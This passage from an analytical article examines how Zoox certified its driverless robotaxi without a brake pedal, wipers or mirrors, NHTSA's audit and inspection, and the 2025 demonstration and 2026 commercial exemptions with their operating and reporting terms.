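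Following the text of the standards keeps the minimum the same for every manufacturer, and the Act requires standards to be objective. If each manufacturer could decide that a requirement had lost its purpose, some would judge less carefully than Zoox, and under self-certification NHTSA would find out only afterwards.

NHTSA has the stronger argument on the wording of the brake rule. Zoox's point about the statute is a reason for NHTSA to rewrite the rule or for a court to strike it down, but until then the rule still requires a foot control. On safety, which side has the stronger argument depends on the requirement.

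### Four requirements, with and without a driver

Zoox sent NHTSA its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2022) on the same day as its reply, and the agency published the reply with most of the answers on individual standards blacked out. The public part describes Zoox's method, which was to look at the origin and safety purpose of each requirement and ask how to serve that purpose in an autonomous vehicle.

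Paragraph S5.3.1 of FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes, which slow a car in normal driving. The likely purpose is to let any driver find the brake by habit and press it hard with both hands still on the wheel. That purpose disappears when nobody drives, and a working pedal on the floor between four passengers would mostly create a risk of accidents. Road tests elsewhere in the standard cover the vehicle's ability to stop quickly. NHTSA accepts much of this reasoning. It wrote in 2020 that, without S5.3.1, a manufacturer could certify a car that has no pedal even though the road tests refer to one, which makes S5.3.1 the standard's only obstacle to omitting the pedal.

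FMVSS 104 requires each vehicle to have "a power-driven windshield wiping system". Zoox had written on Twitter that wipers keep a driver's view clear and that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue". NHTSA quoted this remark in the Special Order, which was awkward for Zoox because it had certified the vehicle as a passenger car.

The remark is nonetheless half right about safety. Passengers can tolerate a wet window, but the ADS needs clear sensors, and Zoox acknowledged in the same post that they must be kept free of water and dirt. The purpose of the rule therefore still applies, but to the sensor pods instead of the windows. Complying with FMVSS 104 would add unnecessary wipers to the robotaxi, while the standard sets no requirement for the sensors. NHTSA has since proposed to lift the wiper and defroster rules for vehicles without manual controls, according to PolicyRisk's *Zoox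 Begs for Break on Self-Driving Car Safety Rules*.

NHTSA asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front, because many provisions depend on it. Headlights go at the front and red lamps at the rear, and FMVSS 111 requires a view of what is behind. The purpose of distinguishing front from rear still applies in full when no human is driving, because other road users need to know which way a vehicle is heading.

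Zoox could have defined the robotaxi's front as either one fixed end or whichever end is leading. With a fixed front, the robotaxi would spend much of its working life in reverse, at speeds no ordinary car reaches backwards, and its lamps would be the wrong way round unless they changed colour. If the front is whichever end is leading, each end must meet the rules for a front and the rules for a rear in turn. This definition suits the vehicle much better, since its lamps swap colours and either end may take the force of a head-on crash. It also departs less from the text of the standards than leaving out a pedal does, because the vehicle always has a front, even when it changes direction.

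Federal rules define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". Nobody in the robotaxi fits that definition. FMVSS 101 requires certain controls to be within the driver's reach and certain warning lights to be visible to the driver. One can conclude either that the robotaxi fails these requirements or that they don't apply to a vehicle without a driver.

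NHTSA asked Zoox whether the vehicle had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. Zoox could not answer yes without treating software as a seated occupant, or no without explaining which rules stop applying when there is no driver. Some of the needs behind those rules remain even without a driver. If the brakes are failing, the ADS, backed by Zoox's staff, has to register the warning and act on it, and a dashboard lamp would not help either of them.

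### The audit and the inspection

The reply did not satisfy NHTSA, which opened an audit, AQ23001, on 3 March 2023 into the process and data behind the certification. The agency was particularly concerned about "unilaterally developed test procedures" and about standards that Zoox had judged inapplicable because of the vehicle's unusual layout.

In 2024, three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. The agency sent Zoox its inspection report that December but did not publish it. The Washington Post obtained copies from the state motor vehicle departments of California and Nevada.

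The inspectors listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The vehicle had no brake pedal, rear-view mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers. Because of rule changes in 2022, the missing steering wheel was not a violation.

By Zoox's account of its testing, it had altered the test procedure for only seven standards. At least one of the eight standards was therefore either one it had assessed by NHTSA's own procedure or one it had decided did not apply.

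Zoox stood by its certification. It told the Post that its discussions with NHTSA concerned mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake, which make sense only for human drivers. That fairly describes most of the findings, but it omits the inspectors' finding that the windshields were not made of the required type of glass. Glass can injure a passenger in a crash as easily as a driver, so Zoox's argument does not apply to the windshields. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called it "a big screwup" and wondered what else crash tests might reveal.

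Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, cautioned that the findings did not necessarily mean the vehicle was unsafe and did not show how well it drove. He saw a more immediate problem in California, where state rules require autonomous vehicles to meet the federal standards. He did not see how the state could let Zoox keep testing without a federal exemption. The California department replied that the federal review was still under way, and Nevada's department said it had taken no action.

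Meanwhile, Zoox was running a small fleet in both states and had given thousands of rides to employees and guests. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described the strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". This is harsh, given that Zoox told NHTSA of its plans beforehand, but the company did gain experience on public roads while the agency was still examining its paperwork.

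### An exemption instead of a ruling

On 5 June 2025 Zoox asked by letter for a demonstration exemption "in order to resolve this matter". It maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, "under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS", but acknowledged that NHTSA read the standards differently. Zoox also asked to keep its robotaxis on the road while the agency considered the request, and expected an exemption to end the audit.

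A footnote shows that Zoox had conceded little. NHTSA had already accepted that a vehicle could lack a driver's seat and some manual controls, and Zoox argued that this might make the remaining requirements ambiguous. It thought the agency could have resolved any ambiguity by reinterpreting the rules, as an industry group that represents Zoox had asked it to do in January. NHTSA insisted that Zoox needed an exemption.

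NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the audit the same day. By then the case covered 64 vehicles, and the exemption applied to all except some from the 2023 model year, which Zoox had withdrawn from public roads. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its purpose-built vehicles complied with the FMVSS. The company said it was excited to "put these discussions behind us", The American Bazaar reported.

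Every Zoox robotaxi on a public road now ran with NHTSA's permission and under its conditions, and Zoox had to drop the 2022 label. But NHTSA closed the audit because Zoox had an exemption. The agency made no final decision on whether the vehicles had broken the rules or Zoox had certified them carelessly, so the findings remained "apparent" noncompliances. Another manufacturer could still argue that a brake pedal is a matter of design rather than performance, although it would have to explain away the 2020 notice and the Zoox example.

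On 22 August 2025, 18 days after the audit closed, Zoox applied for a commercial exemption instead of making the argument again. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox explained in the application how the vehicle's design prevents the company from certifying that it meets parts of eight standards.

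## The federal exemptions of 2025 and 2026

Zoox needed two exemptions. One let it keep its existing robotaxis on the road as long as rides were free, and the other let it build more and charge fares.

### Two ways around the ban

Section 30114 of the federal vehicle safety statute lets NHTSA lift the ban on non-compliant vehicles for research, demonstrations and a few similar purposes. The agency can grant these exemptions by letter for a list of individual vehicles, without having to seek public comment or find that the vehicles are as safe as ordinary cars.

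Section 30113, which NHTSA applies through Part 555 of its regulations, allows commercial use but has stricter requirements. The manufacturer must argue that compliance would cause it severe financial hardship, that an exemption would help it develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or that compliance would stop it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as compliant ones. NHTSA must also invite comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. Zoox relied on the overall safety argument, according to the Federal Register.

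One reason to start with a demonstration exemption was speed. NHTSA answered Zoox's letter of June 2025 in 60 days but took more than 11 months to decide on the commercial application. Another reason was that a Part 555 exemption would not have covered the robotaxis already in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Until July 2026, as Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains, such an exemption could not cover vehicles built before it took effect. The demonstration route had only recently opened to US-built vehicles, although NHTSA acknowledged that the statute had never excluded them.

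The precedents for a commercial exemption were discouraging. In 2020 NHTSA exempted a driverless delivery vehicle made by Nuro, but it was small and slow and had nobody inside to protect. General Motors petitioned in 2018 to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals and withdrew the petition in 2020, according to Shepardson (2026). It filed a second petition in 2022 and withdrew it in October 2024. Ford also filed and withdrew a petition.

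### A year of free rides

Zoox had told NHTSA that it would take no revenue from fares through its app during the demonstration, but added in a footnote that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity. In its letter of 4 August 2025, NHTSA barred all revenue-generating fares, including fees collected through subscriptions.

The agency limited the robotaxis to listed roads in three places, with posted speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox had also mentioned Austin and Miami as later sites. Children under eight could not ride, and those aged 8 to 17 needed an adult with them. A remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the vehicles were running.

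Zoox could operate no more than 50 robotaxis at once until it had filed a month of reports, supplied some performance figures for August and met NHTSA to discuss them. This was a fairly gentle test, since the published text of the letter required Zoox to "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback but not to reach any particular score.

The weather rules were stricter. NHTSA prohibited driving in heavy rain, snow, fog and smoke, in winds above 25 mph, and on roads that were icy, very wet or hidden under large quantities of leaves. A robotaxi nevertheless drove into heavy smoke in June 2026, which led to that summer's recall. This did not necessarily breach the rules, because the letter allowed brief departures from them in an unexpected emergency. However, the smoke ban is of little use if the ADS cannot recognise smoke.

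Zoox had to report a crash or an injury within one business day, and other risky events, such as traffic citations and unexpected lane departures, within five. Every month it also had to list unplanned disengagements of the ADS, unplanned uses of remote help, and all braking or acceleration above 0.5 g (or a lower threshold if the vehicle's braking capability required one). Braking at a steady 0.5 g stops a vehicle travelling at 45 mph in about 41 m and can throw a loose bag off a seat.

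Zoox also had to state how many miles each vehicle had driven that month, which lets NHTSA calculate how often such events occur.

The permission was due to expire on 4 August 2026. When it ended, Zoox would have 15 days to prove that it had exported the vehicles, destroyed them or taken them off public roads. The commercial exemption took effect on 31 July, four days before the expiry date.

### The commercial exemption

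NHTSA announced its decision on 30 July 2026. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis in each of the next two years but may not sell any to the public, according to *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026). The agency also announced an interim rule that day that lets its administrator extend commercial exemptions to vehicles built earlier, which removes the obstacle the existing fleet had faced.

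Many of the terms resemble those of the demonstration. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, not drive in adverse weather, not carry unaccompanied children under eight, and report monthly on events such as disengagements and lane departures. Zoox must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases in advance. Under what the firm calls a "kill switch", NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

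The main new feature is the Operational Authorization, a document in which NHTSA sets the current operating terms. Under an ordinary exemption, those terms would stay much the same for two years, although Zoox may change its software many times. NHTSA can now start Zoox on cautious terms, relax them as the technology improves and tighten them if the vehicles perform badly, without reopening the exemption itself. It can also make the most important decisions, such as where and how fast the robotaxis may drive, after the public comment period has ended. NHTSA said before the decision that it would publish any letters changing the terms.

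### The eight standards

NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards:

| FMVSS | What it requires, in brief | What the robotaxi lacks | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | A system that clears frost and mist from the windshield | A windshield defogger | Sensors outside the cabin, so the ADS does not look through the glass |
| 104 | Powered wipers and a washer | Wipers | Cleaning for the sensors |
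| 108 | Lamps and reflectors of set colours in set positions | Probably a permanent front and rear | Lamps that change colour with the direction of travel |
| 111 | Mirrors and a rear-view image for the driver | Mirrors | Overlapping sensor pods at the four corners |
| 135 | Effective brakes, with a foot control | A brake pedal | An ADS that applies the brakes through either of two control units |
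| 201 | Padded interior surfaces and sun visors | Probably sun visors | Nothing, as there is no driver to dazzle |
| 205 | An approved type of glass for each window | The required windshield glass | Glass of another type |
| 208 | Belts, airbags, injury limits in crash tests, and warning labels | Probably the standard airbag label on a visor | Probably a label of Zoox's own |

The entries for FMVSS 103, 104, 111, 135 and 205 match what NHTSA's inspectors found in 2024. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the vehicle's layout and the agency's other documents.

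FMVSS 201 and 208 matter most to passengers because they contain the main rules on protecting occupants in a crash. The evidence suggests that NHTSA did not waive their injury limits, which would have been far more worrying than an exemption for wipers. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the planned changes to these two standards concern "sun visors and warning labels". Ordinary cars carry an airbag warning on the visor, so a cabin without visors has no place for it. The docket for Zoox's application includes a January 2026 appendix entitled "airbag label". NHTSA had already adapted its crash-protection rules to vehicles without manual controls in 2022, which left less to waive.

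The waived parts of FMVSS 201 and 208 are therefore probably minor. If so, the robotaxi must still meet the crash-performance requirements in both standards, and Zoox must certify that it does. The exemption would then pose less risk to passengers than the standards' titles suggest.

The windshield requirement is harder to dismiss because approved glass also holds together when a head or stone hits it and helps keep people inside the vehicle. The robotaxi's glass may or may not do this equally well.

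### Equal to what?

NHTSA granted the exemption because it judged the robotaxi to be at least as safe overall as a vehicle that meets every standard. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the agency compared.

A narrow comparison would cover only equipment. The robotaxi can stop without a brake pedal, and the sensors it has instead of mirrors cover more than mirrors would. If only equipment is compared, the finding is easy to accept for most of the eight standards. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, seemed to have this comparison in mind when he told Roy that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He then said the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately, treating the quality of the driving as a separate matter.

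A broad comparison would include how safely the vehicle drives. The FMVSS offer no benchmark for this, since even a fully compliant car can be driven unsafely. The obvious benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, but the robotaxis have driven only about 3 million miles, too few for a useful comparison of deaths. NHTSA could learn more from records of minor crashes and from simulations, but the public evidence supports the narrow finding much better than the broad one.

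Congress has considered a broader test for other vehicles. The draft BUILD 250 Act, which a House committee released in May 2026, would require makers of automated commercial vehicles to document that each is at least as safe as a comparable vehicle with a human driver. Baker Donelson reports that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

For the robotaxi, NHTSA relies on the reporting terms to monitor the driving. Suppose that a software fault kills someone once every 10 million miles, which is about nine times the human death rate. The chance that it would have caused a death in the first 3 million miles is

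1 − e^−0.3 = 0.26,

so about three times in four, the fleet's record would still look clean. If Zoox ran 2,500 robotaxis for 240 miles a day each, they would cover 10 million miles in 17 days. A fault that stayed hidden in the small fleet would soon show up in the large one, and NHTSA could stop every vehicle. By then, however, someone would probably have died.

The reports of hard braking, lane departures and calls for remote help are therefore more useful than the crash reports. These events are much more frequent than crashes and usually harmless, so they can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. The reports are less useful for detecting faults that give no warning, such as failing to recognise an unusual object. NHTSA could reduce that risk by using Operational Authorizations to let the fleet grow in steps, and by checking the reports before each step.

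NHTSA can impose this oversight because Zoox needs an exemption. A driverless car that keeps the required human controls needs no approval from NHTSA, as Shepardson notes. Waymo can therefore put new software into a compliant Jaguar without an Operational Authorization, while Zoox needs one because its vehicle lacks items such as a pedal and wipers. Missing wipers, however, have little to do with how well the software drives.

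### For and against in the docket

The public docket on Zoox's application received 120 comments. Supporters included the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, and the Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents technology companies. MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, backed exemptions under defined conditions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited its own study in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*. The study found that widespread use of automated passenger vehicles could prevent 12,000 deaths and 1.4 million accidents a year. That would be about a third of all US road deaths. Because the estimate applies to safe automated vehicles in general, it shows why a good robotaxi would be valuable but is not evidence that Zoox has built one.

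Disabled people have a more direct interest. The American Council of the Blind, whose work includes removing barriers to transport, wrote *Support for Zoox’s petition* (2026). Someone who cannot see well enough to drive gains nothing from a rule that every car must have a pedal. This is relevant to the public interest, which NHTSA has to consider alongside safety.

Transport unions opposed the exemption. Greg Regan, president of the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, set out their case in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). He quoted NHTSA's guidance that exemptions are "not a device to excuse non-compliance" merely because compliance is inconvenient or clashes with a manufacturer's preferred design. If a design differs greatly from existing vehicles, the guidance suggests asking for a new rule instead. Regan warned that many companies would follow Zoox,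 and that the terms of its exemption would become the industry standard without the usual rule-making.

This is a good argument about how to regulate, because Zoox chose to leave out the pedal and could have built a robotaxi that complied. It is a weaker argument about safety, because a pedal that nobody is meant to press does not make passengers safer. NHTSA granted the exemption while working on new rules.

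Regan also feared that passengers might be unable to get out after a crash or system failure. The doors have an emergency release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but it may be harder to use in a smoke-filled cabin. He also raised the risk of hacking, a serious concern for a fleet that receives software updates and remote guidance over a network. He complained that Zoox had given too little detail about its operational design domain, which the public had difficulty judging because Zoox had redacted parts of its application.

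If NHTSA approved the petition, the unions wanted advance approval of any change to the operational design domain, a ban on marketing the vehicles to public transport agencies, and data on malfunctions and remote interventions. The final terms partly meet these requests. NHTSA controls the operating conditions through its authorizations and receives monthly reports on many of the events that Regan listed. However, much of that information goes to the agency rather than to the public, and the unions had asked for transparency.

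### Paid rides and the rules to come

Zoox announced on 5 August 2026 that it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). If it kept to that schedule, it collected its first fares more than five and a half years after unveiling the vehicle. Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported that in early September Zoox began serving its first airport, with rides between the Las Vegas airport and the Strip.

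Federal permission does not override state law. Zoox said other markets would follow as it met each state's requirements for commercial service (Inland News Today, *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). In California, a company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and then permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for driverless rides. The federal exemption should at least answer the objection that Zoox was testing there in a vehicle that did not meet federal standards. Zoox is still expanding in the state, and began driving the robotaxi in Santa Monica in November 2026, with employees as the first riders and a public waiting list to follow (Hall, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, 2026).

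Zoox's exemption lasts until 31 July 2028, but the company may not need it for that long. NHTSA has proposed changes to the standards on defrosters, wipers and brakes, and plans others on lamps, mirrors, sun visors and warning labels. The agency says exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary once these changes are complete. Its list covers seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption but omits FMVSS 205, on glass, so Zoox might have to fit a different windshield or apply for another exemption.

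Rules for the driving itself will probably take longer. NHTSA is funding a $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. The consortium is to last three years, which would end in mid-2029 if counted from the announcement. If NHTSA drops the pedal and wiper rules before then, Zoox could certify its robotaxi like any other car, this time with the agency's agreement. Zoox would then no longer need an Operational Authorization, and NHTSA would lose its power to set terms for the robotaxi's driving before it had a standard to replace them.
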